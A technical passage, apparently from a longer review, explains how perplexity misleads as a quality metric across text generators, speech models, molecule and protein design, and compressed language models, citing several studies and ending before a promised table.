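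The result held across a range of k. Periodic samplers with unigram entropies between 5.18 and 5.64 nats, well within the range of trained models, had generative perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14. On a collection of short news texts, a 64-token list had a generative perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text.

### Why unigram entropy misses the collapse

Periodic-400 uses 400 tokens about equally often, so its unigram entropy is close to the maximum for 400 tokens, log 400 = 5.99 nats. Real text scores lower because a few words are much more common than the rest. Unigram entropy doesn't measure differences between texts, so 1,024 copies of a text score the same as one copy.

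Fluent text can also score misleadingly well on these measures. Jiang and colleagues copied one real passage 512 times. The copies had a generative perplexity of 6.43 and a unigram entropy of 5.74 nats. A set of 512 different real passages scored worse on both, with a perplexity of 15.14 and an entropy of 5.44 nats.

Amin and colleagues prove that the problem affects any pair of scores computed on one text at a time. If each possible text is a point whose coordinates are its two scores, a generator's average scores lie within the outline of these points, and the best trade-offs lie at the outline's corners or on the straight edges between them. A generator that alternates between two texts can therefore match any optimal trade-off. This remains true if a stronger scorer replaces GPT-2.

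Subtracting H(G) would leave only the divergence, but nobody can estimate the entropy of long texts from benchmark samples. With 1,024 different texts, the simplest estimate is log 1,024, or 6.9 nats per text, whether the generator could have produced thousands of other texts or billions. Franca and Tong instead used position-wise entropy, which measures how much the token at each position varies between texts. It is zero for Periodic. But when they divided generative perplexity by the exponential of this entropy, Mirror beat every trained diffusion model, because position-wise entropy counts the copied half of the text as new.

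### Comparing whole collections of texts

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, proposed a measure that compares a generator's texts with human texts as two distributions. GPT-2 turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the real and generated vectors together into groups, 500 by default. Counting the members of each group gives one histogram for real text, P, and one for generated text, Q. A direct KL divergence would be infinite whenever a group contained only one kind of text, so MAUVE compares both histograms with a mixture:

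mixture = λP + (1 − λ)Q

KL(Q || mixture) grows when the generator writes things that people don't, and KL(P || mixture) grows when it fails to write things that people do. Both errors are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and varying λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve of the trade-off between them. The score is the area under this curve.

Pillutla and colleagues asked people to compare texts from eight combinations of GPT-2 size and decoder. MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how human-like people found the texts, compared with 0.81 for generative perplexity, which they defined as the gap between the perplexities of generated and human text. That definition is more sensible than the one most later papers use, but it is still easy to game. A sampler that began with random tokens and then steered towards the human perplexity came within 0.05 of it, but its MAUVE was only 0.06.

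Energy distance also starts by turning each text into a vector. With x and x′ for real texts and y and y′ for generated ones, it is

2 × average |x − y| − average |x − x′| − average |y − y′|

If both collections come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel. If the generator repeats itself, the last average shrinks and the distance grows. Franca and Tong's vectors contain hand-designed features of a text's entities and discourse structure. Plaid scored 0.43 and Periodic-400 scored 28.6.

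Franca and Tong's own measure, Jeffreys coding divergence, uses compression and requires no neural network. They fit one compressor to real text and another to generated text, then use both to compress held-out text of each kind. The extra bits per byte used to compress real text with the generated-text compressor measure what the generator leaves out. The extra bits used to compress generated text with the real-text compressor measure what it wrongly adds. The divergence is the average of these two quantities. For Plaid, the two are nearly equal, at 0.085 and 0.075 bits per byte. For ELF-M, another diffusion model, they are 0.181 and 0.050, which suggests that its text is realistic but has too little variety.

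The compressors predict each bit from at most the previous 20 bits, or two and a half bytes, so the measure reflects spelling and short letter patterns but not coherence. Mirror scores 0.479, barely worse than the worst trained model's 0.456.

### How the rankings change

The table shows how six of Franca and Tong's 12 trained generators rank among the 12 under different measures. The second column combines six distributional metrics, including the three above. Nemotron, a large language model, compared pairs of full texts, while nine people compared pairs of 35-word excerpts.

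| Model | Generative perplexity | Distributional metrics | Nemotron | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBit-M | 1 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Plaid | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ELF-M | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Autoregressive Transformer | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| RePlaid | 9 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| MDLM | 12 | 4 | 9 | 11 |

CoBit-M drops from first place to last because its texts resemble one another. More sampling steps lowered its generative perplexity but increased the energy distance between its texts and real ones.

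Three of the four language-model judges placed all the untrained samplers below all the trained models. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, picked no winner in 93% of comparisons. Nemotron's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with people's. Franca and Tong recommend such judges over generative perplexity, but their published ratings imply a nearly identical correlation of 0.66 between generative perplexity and people's ratings of the 12 trained models. The combined distributional ranking has a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's ratings of those models.

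This does not discredit the distributional metrics, because people who read one pair of excerpts at a time cannot notice that a generator repeats itself across excerpts. The human ratings are also rough. They come from 300 comparisons and place real text behind ELF-M and Plaid. Distributional rankings, however, depend heavily on how the metric represents a text. Changing the network that converts text into vectors moved ELF-M from second place to ninth, while changing the distance formula made little difference.

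A language model used as a judge can take variety into account if it is given several outputs together. Amin and colleagues gave a judge groups of eight texts from the same generator and had it score each text and sort the group by content. They compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a model trained to generate in few steps, this way. DiDi-Instruct's texts had 1.5 to 4.7 times lower perplexity in all eight comparisons, but the judge rated MDLM's quality higher in seven and equal in one, and its variety higher in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences.

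### Perplexity for speech

Spoken language models convert audio into tokens and predict them one by one, as text models do. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (Hsu, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) examines SALMon, a benchmark for these models. Each item is a pair of recordings with the same opening. One continues normally, and in the other the speaker, mood, background noise or room suddenly changes. The model passes if its own perplexity over all tokens, called global token perplexity, is lower for the normal recording.

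A sudden change raises the negative log-likelihood only briefly, so unrelated differences over the rest of the recording can outweigh it. Hsu and colleagues tried three alternatives. The windowed version takes the worst half-second anywhere in the recording. The localized version takes the half-second right after the shared opening. The normalized version measures how much the opening helps to predict the continuation:

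−log [P(token | everything before it) / P(token | the continuation so far)]

To find out which version best reflects the speech that a model produces, they had listeners rate generated continuations from 1 to 5. Across seven models, the correlation with these ratings was 0.62 for global perplexity, 0.72 for the localized version and 0.73 for the normalized one. A score computed from the generated audio itself, using networks that recognize speakers and sounds, reached 0.81. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 0.64 for global perplexity and 0.80 for the best alternative.)

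The comparison covers only seven models, and the advantage is less consistent when they are ranked separately for each kind of change. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was then 0.44 for global perplexity, 0.48 for normalized, 0.50 for windowed and only 0.40 for localized. A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good speech. Normalization raised the best model, Llama-Mimi, from 81% to 90% on the benchmark, close to the human average of 92%, but listeners rated its continuations only 3.29 out of 5.

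Perplexity works better for detecting gibberish. Some speech generators produce clear, natural-sounding audio that contains no real words, and software that predicts sound quality rates it highly. de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025), in *Are These Even Words?*, scored such audio by its log-perplexity under separate speech models. They also tried transcribing it with speech recognition and scoring the transcript with GPT-2.

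Ten people transcribed 125 recordings from systems that generate speech from silent video of a speaker's lips. The scores' correlation with the transcribers' word error rate was 0.59 for the best transcription method, 0.58 for a speech model called TWIST, and 0.01 for DistillMOS, which predicts quality ratings. Using a more robust speech recognizer lowered the 0.59 to 0.50, probably because it turned unclear sounds into plausible sentences.

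The two studies are compatible because SALMon tests whether voices and background sounds stay consistent, while gibberish is a failure of language. Hsu and colleagues expect global perplexity to remain the best choice for evaluating meaning. Perplexity can detect gibberish, but it does not measure whether a fluent sentence matches what the speaker said.

### When the score is usable

Generative perplexity is useful for finding local errors, which MAUVE can miss. Jiang and colleagues took real texts of 128 tokens and replaced 13 tokens in the middle of each with tokens from another text. Generative perplexity rose from 26.0 to 44.2, while MAUVE barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.958. Doubling the spaces between words instead lowered MAUVE to 0.07 but improved generative perplexity to 14.3. A developer therefore needs both kinds of measure, along with a count of duplicates and near-duplicates.

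Scores are comparable only if the scorer, text length and sampler settings match, including the numerical precision of the random draws. With 32-bit random numbers, a sampler draws rare tokens less often than it should, which acts like a lower temperature. In Amin and colleagues' tests, switching from 64 to 32 bits cut MDLM's generative perplexity from 107.1 to 42.5. This may explain why Franca and Tong report 110.5 for MDLM while Jiang and colleagues report 42.3, both with 1,024 steps.

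The perplexity of generated text should be compared with that of real text, because a lower score isn't necessarily better. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, a version of ELF scored 7.30, less than half the 15.11 of real text, but its MAUVE score, which measures similarity to human text from 0 to 1, was 0.006.

Pynadath and colleagues recommend running each model at many temperatures, plotting generative perplexity against unigram entropy, and comparing models where their entropies match. This removes the easiest way to get a better perplexity, which is to lower the entropy. But it assumes that generators with higher unigram entropy produce more varied text, which Periodic-400 shows is not always true. They suggest an entropy range of 5.21 to 5.66 nats, based on real text. That range would have excluded one of Amin and colleagues' better samplers, a version of MDLM with 256 steps, a temperature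 of 0.9 and 32-bit draws. Its unigram entropy was 5.13 nats, but their default judge scored it higher than the standard version for both quality and variety.

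## Designing molecules and proteins

Chemists can make and test only a few of the molecules that a generative model produces. Perplexity is a convenient way to choose among them because the model that generates a molecule can also score it. But a low perplexity only shows that a design resembles the training data. How well it predicts that the design will work depends on how much information the data contain about the property the chemist wants.

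### From strings to drug candidates

A SMILES string lists the atoms of a molecule in order, with parentheses around side branches and matching digits where a ring closes. Benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, is written c1ccccc1. A chemical language model is usually an autoregressive model trained on such strings. A missing parenthesis or a carbon atom with five bonds makes a string invalid. The SELFIES notation avoids this problem because every SELFIES string decodes to a molecule.

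Pre-training on a large chemical library produces a model of molecules in general. To turn it into a design tool, a chemist can fine-tune it on a few known ligands, which are molecules that bind to the protein of interest, and then sample from it. Flam-Shepherd, Zhu and Aspuru-Guzik (2021), in *Keeping it Simple*, use three common measures to describe the resulting batch:

- Validity is the share of generated strings that decode to a chemically possible molecule.
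- Uniqueness is the share of valid molecules that remain after removing duplicates.
- Novelty is the share of unique molecules that do not appear in the training data.

Even a tiny model can do well on validity, uniqueness and novelty. In *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one million parameters on 100 million tokens. After a single pass over the data, 93.7% of the strings it generated were valid, all the valid molecules were unique, and 99.9% were new.

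The Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) is a stricter test. It works like the Fréchet Inception Distance for images, but takes its features from ChemNet, a network that predicts the biological activity of drugs. Lower scores are better.

Goal-directed optimization tests how quickly a model finds molecules with a desired property. A scoring program, called an oracle, rates each molecule, and the model may use it only a fixed number of times. Balaji and colleagues use a common form of reinforcement learning for this. It starts with two copies of the pre-trained model, a fixed one called the prior and a trainable one called the agent. The agent generates a batch, the oracle scores it, and training moves the agent's log-likelihood for the best molecules towards a target:

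target = log P_prior(x) + σ × s(x)

Here s(x) is the molecule's score, between 0 and 1, and σ is a constant. The prior's log-likelihood keeps the agent close to known chemistry, while the score pulls it towards the goal.

### Ranking designs by perplexity

Moret, Grisoni and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity-Based Molecule Ranking and Bias Estimation of Chemical Language Models*, argue for ranking designs by perplexity. They pre-trained a small recurrent network on about 1.6 million molecules from ChEMBL, a database of compounds with known biological activity. They picked 10 human proteins at random and fine-tuned copies of the network on 5, 10, 20 or 40 ligands of each, all active at concentrations below one micromolar. Fine-tuning lasted 100 epochs, and after every second epoch they sampled 1,000 strings and computed their perplexity.

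They compared each design's perplexity with its average distance from the ligands used in fine-tuning. The distance is one minus the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. With 5 or 10 ligands, the correlation began at about 0.3 and settled at about 0.5. Larger sets tended to reach 0.5 sooner. The results were similar whether the features described substructures or the arrangement of groups important for binding.

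Designs with low perplexity therefore tend to look like known ligands, but a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance. Moret and colleagues suggest that perplexity captures other information the model has learned. Perplexity could equally reflect things that don't matter to a chemist, such as how common a pattern of symbols is.

The experiment did not test whether any design binds to its protein. Fine-tuning directly lowers the perplexity of the ligands, so similar molecules should score well too. Similar molecules often have similar effects, which makes the ranking a reasonable first filter, but it hinders a chemist who wants something unlike the known drugs. An earlier study by the same group found new bioactive compounds with beam search, so highly probable designs can be active. To show that the ranking helps, someone would have to synthesize both highly and poorly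 ranked designs and compare their activity.

A design can also have low perplexity just because it is a common kind of molecule. To detect this, Moret and colleagues rank the same designs under the model before and after fine-tuning. The "delta" score is the rank before fine-tuning minus the rank after. A design that ranks 600th before and 20th after has a positive delta, because fine-tuning raised its rank. One that ranks 5th before and 20th after has a negative delta, and Moret and colleagues advise against pursuing it.

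More than 40% of the designs had a negative delta during the first 20 epochs, and more than 10% still did at the end. Moret and colleagues conclude that 10% to 40% of the designs came from generic pre-training. The delta score can't establish that share, because it only compares ranks. Both rankings cover the same 1,000 designs, so the differences add up to zero, and whenever the rankings differ, some designs must have a negative delta even if fine-tuning made every design more probable. A likelihood ratio between the two models would avoid this problem. The delta score is still useful for comparing designs with one another. Among the 50 designs with the lowest perplexity, at most 3% had a negative delta.

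Moret and colleagues also found that ordinary sampling produced designs with lower perplexity than beam search did, even though beam search looks for probable strings. But beam search kept only 10 or 50 candidates, while sampling generated 1,000 strings. Perplexity also divides by the length of the string, whereas standard beam search maximizes the total probability. Sampling's advantage shrank when the researchers excluded designs too similar to a known ligand. With five ligands, sampling then did better in 72% of cases.

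### Invalid strings as a filter

Michael Skinnider argued in a 2024 paper that invalid SMILES strings are useful, although many researchers consider them a defect and have tried to eliminate them. He found that invalid strings tend to be low-likelihood samples, so discarding them removes some of the model's worst output. Forcing every string to be valid, as SELFIES does, biased the structures of the generated molecules and made them match the training data less well. This filtering of invalid strings is somewhat like nucleus sampling for text, which also removes improbable output, but it uses chemical rules to identify what to remove.

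Flam-Shepherd and colleagues' results partly agree. They trained the same kind of recurrent network on SMILES and on SELFIES and compared the properties of 10,000 generated molecules with those of the training data. On a collection that mixed four types of molecule, 96.9% of the SMILES strings were valid, compared with 100% for SELFIES, but the molecular weights of the SMILES model's output were about twice as close to those of the training data (a distance of 5.5 against 11.4). The SMILES model also came closer to the training data on a collection of molecules with extreme solubility scores. But 72% of its molecules there were new, compared with 87% for SELFIES, and Flam-Shepherd and colleagues suspect that it had memorized more. SELFIES did better on very large molecules, whose long strings leave more room for error.

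Balaji and colleagues' larger models gave the opposite result. With 32 million parameters and trained on the PubChem library, the SELFIES model had a better FCD than the SMILES model (2.4 versus 5.1), although the SMILES model had the better likelihood per molecule. Whether validity rules help or hurt seems to depend on the data and the model, so it is worth testing both notations.

### Larger models, nearly the same designs

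The main evidence that a better likelihood often doesn't lead to better drug candidates comes from more than 30,000 experiments by Balaji and colleagues, with models of up to a billion parameters. To keep the tests fair, they removed from the training data every molecule too similar to any of about 21,000 known active compounds.

The design test covered 22 optimization tasks, with 10,000 oracle calls for each. The score for a task is the average reward of the 10 best molecules found so far, averaged over the whole run, so finding good molecules early raises the score. As the models grew from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, the negative log-likelihood fell from 54.1 to 45.0 bits per molecule, but the total score rose only from 16.45 to 16.68 out of 22, or about 0.01 per task. Binding scores from docking, a simulation of how a molecule fits into a protein, also hardly changed, with the total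 over five proteins going from −65.8 to −66.2 kilocalories per mole (lower is better).

The training target helps explain this. A difference of 9.1 bits is 6.3 nats, and Balaji and colleagues tried values of σ between 500 and 2,500. Even at 500, a difference of 0.013 in the score shifts the target by more than 6.3 nats, so the prior's exact probabilities matter little once training uses the oracle's scores. Pre-training mainly has to give the agent a starting point that produces valid and varied molecules, and a model with 5 million parameters already provides one.

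The procedure may hide some of the remaining differences. Each run began with a memory of 100 high-scoring molecules from an existing library, which gave every model the same head start. The model with 32 million parameters also scored at least 0.9, close to the ceiling, on six of the 22 tasks, while every model and every competing method scored below 0.4 on two others.

Xu and colleagues object to using such benchmarks as evidence about scaling, because the scores depend largely on the search method and on how the reward is defined. Balaji and colleagues interpret their own benchmarks similarly, as tests of how efficiently fine-tuning exploits the oracle. They also cite Medina and colleagues, who found that the rate of successful designs levels off as models grow. A better model could still help on harder tasks, but likelihood does not seem to limit the search for current methods. Pre-training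 a model with 5 million parameters takes about 40,000 times less computation than pre-training one with a billion, and each reinforcement learning update takes about 200 times less.

Sample quality follows a less regular pattern than the loss. The table shows models trained on SMILES strings from PubChem. Scaffold similarity compares the ring systems of generated and real molecules, and higher values are better.

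| Parameters | Bits per molecule | Valid strings | FCD | Scaffold similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 71.5 | 31.0% | 3.92 | 0.469 |
| 5 million | 54.1 | 90.1% | 2.84 | 0.722 |
| 32 million | 48.1 | 96.1% | 5.12 | 0.314 |
| 157 million | 46.0 | 96.8% | 5.05 | 0.330 |
| 300 million | 45.5 | 97.2% | 4.95 | 0.335 |
| 1 billion | 45.0 | 97.8% | 4.82 | 0.340 |

The smallest model has a better FCD than the largest, even though more than two thirds of its strings are invalid. One reason is that FCD is computed only on valid molecules, whereas likelihood penalizes a model for assigning probability to invalid strings. But invalid strings explain little of the difference in loss. If the smallest model gave them no probability and scaled up the probabilities of valid strings to compensate, its loss would fall by log₂(1/0.31), or 1.7 bits, and would still be about 70 bits per molecule.

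All of the deterioration happens between 5 and 32 million parameters, after which FCD improves slowly as the loss falls. Balaji and colleagues do not identify what changed between those two sizes. But a model can have a better likelihood and still produce bad samples, as in the mixture of a good image model with noise. Replacing half of a model's samples with noise raises the loss by at most one bit per molecule, less than the six bits by which the loss fell between the two sizes.

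The mismatch also depends on the library. As models trained on two smaller libraries grew from 0.5 to 32 million parameters, FCD fell along with the loss, from 1.82 to 0.14 on MOSES and from 3.13 to 0.22 on ChEMBL. Likelihood may therefore be a good guide to sample quality only on narrow collections.

### Does a lower loss help to predict properties?

Chemical language models also serve as a basis for predicting properties such as toxicity or solubility. This is a separate test of pre-training because it requires no search or sampling. Balaji and colleagues found that larger models contain more chemical information, although this hardly improved their design scores. Simple linear predictors trained on the models' internal activations explained 0.57 of the variance in the optimization objectives for the smallest model and 0.78 for the largest.

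Three other studies from 2026 tested property prediction on standard datasets and reached different conclusions. Xu and colleagues trained 300 models that predict the next token, and conclude that the benefits of scale reliably carry over to property prediction. On three physical properties, including solubility, the error fell steadily as the models grew. Their results on Tox21, a set of toxicity tests, fit this conclusion less well, because performance with several of the molecular notations peaked at 16 million parameters and then declined.

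Sagawa and Kojima (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* They trained models to fill in masked tokens and tested them on 36 tasks, varying model size, the amount of data and the length of training separately. Increasing any of the three lowered the loss. Larger models usually predicted properties better. More data improved predictions up to about 2.7 billion tokens, but at 5.3 billion the gains were small or the predictions got worse.

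When Sagawa and Kojima fine-tuned the whole network for each task, performance levelled off before the end of the first pass over the pre-training data. When they froze the network and trained only a linear predictor on top, performance tended to decline as pre-training continued, and a lower loss went with worse predictions on 26 of the 36 tasks. Two proposed replacements for the loss, one based on its curvature and one on the direction of its gradients, did not predict performance reliably either.

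The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that larger models tend to help. Xu and colleagues used datasets of up to 3 billion tokens, close to the point where Sagawa and Kojima stopped seeing gains, and took their main results from a single pass over the data. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the conditions in which Sagawa and Kojima found problems. The training objectives also differ, so the gains may end at a different point for each kind of model.

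Sieben and Zimmermann (2026), in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, asked how useful the pre-training is. Across 64 datasets, their models did worse overall than XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. They gave XGBoost only a list of each molecule's substructures and 217 computed properties. Increasing the pre-training data from 8 to 100 million molecules did not close the gap, which agrees with Sagawa and Kojima's finding about data. Adding the language model's output to XGBoost's inputs did not improve its results on any of the six datasets tested.

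On some tasks, pre-training a model on English Wikipedia articles, split into tokens as if they were SMILES strings, recovered much of the benefit of pre-training on real molecules. Part of the benefit apparently comes from giving the network better starting weights, which accounted for 8% to 28% of the gain on most tasks and all of it on one. Simple statistics about which tokens occur together explain some more. On two tasks, part of the gain required real molecules.

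Likelihood still has some use for property prediction, but it is a poor way to choose a model or decide when to stop training. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing saved checkpoints on a small validation set from the target task. In Sieben and Zimmermann's experiments, training the network to predict the 217 computed properties worked better than training it to fill in masked tokens.

### A peptide made of one amino acid

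Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and scientists write them as strings with one letter per amino acid. In *Accelerating Antimicrobial Discovery with Controllable Deep Generative Models and Molecular Dynamics*, Das, Sercu and colleagues (2020) wanted to design new ones that kill bacteria. To check their generators, they trained a separate language model on about 93,000 peptides of up to 25 amino acids and used it to compute perplexities:

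| Sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random amino acids | 27.29 |
| Real peptides held out from training | 13.26 |
| Known antimicrobial peptides | 5.58 |
| Output of a collapsed generator | 3.82 |
| One amino acid repeated throughout | 3.48 |

A chain that repeats a single letter gets the best score. Das and colleagues explain that the training peptides contain repeated stretches, so the model has learned to give further repeats a high probability. At these rates, a repeated chain of 20 amino acids is about 2^39 times as probable as a typical real one. There are only 20 such chains, so together they account for almost none of the total probability and lie far outside the typical set.

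The collapsed generator was a variational autoencoder with a badly chosen training setting. Choosing the generator with the lowest perplexity would have selected it. Das and colleagues instead looked for a perplexity close to the 13.26 of real peptides, and their preferred generator scored 12.87. They also measured how accurately each generator reconstructed real peptides, which made the collapse obvious.

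Perplexity played a smaller part in choosing the final candidates. Das and colleagues rejected peptides with a perplexity above 16.04, but a repetitive chain would still pass because its perplexity is low. They also screened the peptides with classifiers for properties such as toxicity, and simulated how the peptides interact with a cell membrane. Of the 20 peptides they synthesized, two were highly effective against a range of bacteria. This result supports the procedure as a whole, but doesn't show how much perplexity contributed.

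### Why a better model of evolution can predict fitness worse

Likelihood is more justified as a measure of function for proteins than for small molecules. As Balaji and colleagues note, chemical libraries contain molecules that are easy to make or that fill a gap in the collection, whereas natural proteins have survived selection. A mutation that makes a protein improbable under a good model of natural sequences may well be one that selection has eliminated.

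To test whether a protein's likelihood predicts how well it works, researchers use deep mutational scanning, an experiment that measures the "fitness" of thousands of variants of a protein. Depending on the experiment, fitness can mean activity, stability, binding or the growth of the organism. Researchers then calculate the rank correlation between the variants' measured fitness and their likelihood under a model that was not trained on the measurements.

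However, a protein database is a biased sample of functional proteins, since many sequences are similar only because they share an ancestor. Weinstein and colleagues (2022) showed that a model that matches the database more closely can therefore estimate fitness less accurately, and *ProGen2* (Nijkamp, Ruffolo and colleagues, 2022) summarizes their argument. Let p₀ be the distribution of sequences in the database, and p∞ the distribution that evolution would settle into if it ran for long enough. In this theory, log p∞ is proportional to log fitness. Maximum likelihood brings the model closer to p₀, which can move it further from p∞ if the two differ.

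Suppose a protein can have the amino acid A or G at one position and L or V at another, and all four combinations work equally well. Most sequences in the database descend from two ancestors, one with AL and the other with GV:

| Variant | True share at equal fitness | Share in the database | Flexible model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL | 25% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| GV | 25% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
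| AV | 25% | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| GL | 25% | 5% | 5% | 25% |

The flexible model reproduces the database exactly and makes AL nine times as probable as AV, which wrongly suggests that AL is fitter. The simple model treats the two positions as independent. Each amino acid appears in half the sequences, so this model gives every combination a probability of 25%, which is correct. Yet its negative log-likelihood on the database is 2 bits per sequence, compared with 1.47 for the flexible model. More data of the same kind would not help, because the flexible model already matches the database.

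The example depends on the positions being independent. If AV and GL were rare because those combinations do not fold, the flexible model would be right and the simple one wrong. Likelihood scores cannot be used to distinguish these two situations, because the database would be the same in both.

### The evidence from ProGen2

Nijkamp and colleagues trained four sizes of the protein language model ProGen2 and found both patterns. In the table, the second column gives perplexity on held-out natural proteins, and the third gives the average rank correlation with fitness for variants that are mostly one or two mutations from a natural protein. The remaining columns cover more distant variants of three proteins. For chorismate mutase, an enzyme, and GFP, a fluorescent protein, the score is the chance of ranking a working variant above a failed one. For GB1, it reflects the fitness of the 100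 variants the model ranks highest.

| Parameters | Perplexity | Close variants | Chorismate mutase | GFP | GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151 million | 12.9 | 0.456 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 764 million | 11.2 | 0.505 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 2.7 billion | 11.1 | 0.485 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 6.4 billion | 9.9 | 0.476 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

For close variants, the correlation peaks at 764 million parameters, although perplexity keeps improving. Nijkamp and colleagues see this as support for Weinstein and colleagues' theory in large models trained on many protein families. The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because it covers only four sizes and the models also differed in learning rate, batch size and training length. The perplexity and fitness figures in the row for 764 million parameters also come from different versions of the model.

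The larger models did better on GFP and GB1. Nijkamp and colleagues suggest that smaller models are especially poor at describing sequences far from any natural one. GB1 also has few known relatives, and its mutations interact strongly, so a model that treats positions as nearly independent would miss many important effects.

The choice of training data can matter more than model size. The smallest ProGen2 model predicted the fitness of close variants better than the largest RITA model, with a correlation of 0.456 against 0.443, although the RITA model has about ten times as many parameters. But data that seem more relevant do not always help. In predicting how strongly antibodies bind, a ProGen2 model trained only on antibodies reached a correlation of 0.37, while the general models reached 0.40 to 0.44.

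More recent work also finds limits to scaling. Xu and colleagues report that in 2025 Spinner and colleagues attributed irregular scaling in protein models to redundant data and changes in the mix of sequences. Adding many sequences to a database can add little information about fitness.

### Where lower perplexity does help

Many protein models learn to fill in masked amino acids, so they do not provide an ordinary likelihood. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2024), in *Pseudo-perplexity in One Fell Swoop for Protein Fitness Estimation*, use a substitute that hides one amino acid at a time:

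pseudo-perplexity = exp(−(1/L) × Σ log P(amino acid i | all the others))

L is the length of the protein. An exact calculation requires a separate run of the model for every position, so a small additional network was trained to estimate all the terms from a single run. With ESM2, a widely used model with 650 million parameters, the score had an average rank correlation of 0.403 with measured fitness across 217 experiments on substitutions. A simpler score that compares only the mutated positions reached 0.430. Averaging over the whole protein seems to add more noise than information when only a few positions have changed.

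The simpler score doesn't work when a mutation inserts or deletes amino acids, because the original and mutated sequences no longer line up. In 66 experiments with such mutations, pseudo-perplexity had a correlation of 0.574, compared with 0.503 for a ProGen2 model of similar size. Most of those experiments measured stability, so the result may not hold for activity or binding.

Kantroo and colleagues also found that reconstructed ancestral proteins score as fitter than modern ones by pseudo-perplexity, which agrees with reports that such proteins are unusually stable. But the scores may instead reflect the statistical reconstruction, which tends to choose common amino acids. A language model would give these a high probability whether or not the protein was fitter.

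A more direct test is to lower a model's perplexity on a single protein and see whether its predictions about that protein improve. *One Protein Is All You Need* (2024) describes a method that briefly continues a model's training on the one sequence being studied, makes the prediction, and then resets the model. This usually helped, and smaller models gained the most. On the fitness benchmark ProteinGym, the method raised the average correlation from 0.326 to 0.359 for the smallest ProGen2 model and from 0.372 to 0.382 for the version with 2.7 billion parameters. ESM2 with 650 million parameters barely improved, from 0.414 to 0.415.

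The method also improved predictions of protein structure. On 18 difficult proteins, it raised the average TM-score of ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM2, from 0.465 to 0.505. A TM-score of 1 is a perfect match. One protein's score rose from 0.29 to 0.92 as its perplexity fell. Seven of the 18 predictions improved significantly and two got moderately worse.

These gains are consistent with Weinstein and colleagues' argument, which concerns how closely a model fits a whole database. Training on one protein corrects a poor fit in the region that matters for the prediction, and it helped most for proteins with few known relatives, where the original model had the least to learn from. Too much of this training would be harmful, because a model that memorized the sequence would have a perplexity of 1 but could not predict which mutations the protein can tolerate. For structure prediction,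 the method therefore uses the model from the training step with the highest predicted confidence in the structure, even if a later step has a lower perplexity.

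## Checking a model after quantization or pruning

Large language models need a lot of memory, so developers often shrink them before release. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights or whole components. Developers usually check the result by computing perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, before and after the change. If perplexity has hardly risen, people tend to assume the smaller model is nearly as good as the original.

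### What an average hides

Suppose 0.5% of the tokens in the test text carry rare facts, such as the name of a minor battle, and compression raises the negative log-likelihood of each by 3 nats. The model then gives those tokens a twentieth of their former probability, so it has practically lost the facts. If nothing else changes, the average rises by 0.005 × 3 = 0.015 nats, and perplexity by 1.5%. Perplexity would rise just as much if every token became 0.015 nats harder to predict, a change users would be unlikely to notice.

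*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average can even hide a model's failure at a whole task, in this case copying a string of bits. Changing one bit of a long string hardly affects a Transformer's output, so a model that confidently copies one long string will give the same output for a string that differs in a single bit, and that output will be wrong. If the model gives the correct value of that bit a probability of 0.001 and every other bit's correct value a probability of 1, the total loss is 6.9 nats. The perplexity is then 2.0 for a string of 10 bits, but 1.007 for a string of 1,000.

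According to *Damage Predicts Recovery* (Ye, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), Jaiswal and colleagues' LLM-KICK benchmark had shown by 2024 that pruning can leave perplexity nearly unchanged while substantially harming performance on tasks that require knowledge. Quantization did less harm.

### Rounding to four bits

The simplest quantizer divides the range of a group of numbers into equal steps and rounds each number to the nearest step. With 4 bits there are 15 levels, from −7 to 7:

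step = largest absolute value / 7

If the largest value is 7, the step is 1, and anything smaller than 0.5 becomes zero. If one value is 70, the step is 10, and everything smaller than 5 becomes zero. A single outlier can therefore turn most of the other values into zeros.

Outliers are common in a model's activations, the intermediate values that it computes for each token. Many quantizers therefore first multiply the activations by a rotation matrix, which mixes the values without changing their overall size. For example, a rotation can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). The quantizer rounds the rotated values and then reverses the rotation. It may also clip the largest values, which allows smaller rounding steps for the rest.

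### Perplexity as a ranking and as a measure of damage

*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) compared activation quantizers on four models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each version of a model had to answer 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from NQ-Open from memory.

Perplexity ranked the quantizers well. In 33 of 34 pairs of settings for the same model, the setting that raised perplexity more also reduced closed-book accuracy more. Some settings were deliberately poor, which probably made them easier to rank. Perplexity also worked well for choosing how much to clip.

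Perplexity was a much worse guide to how much accuracy a model lost. The table shows the rotated 4-bit version of each model with the clipping that gave the lowest perplexity. The last two columns give the share of its original accuracy that each model lost.

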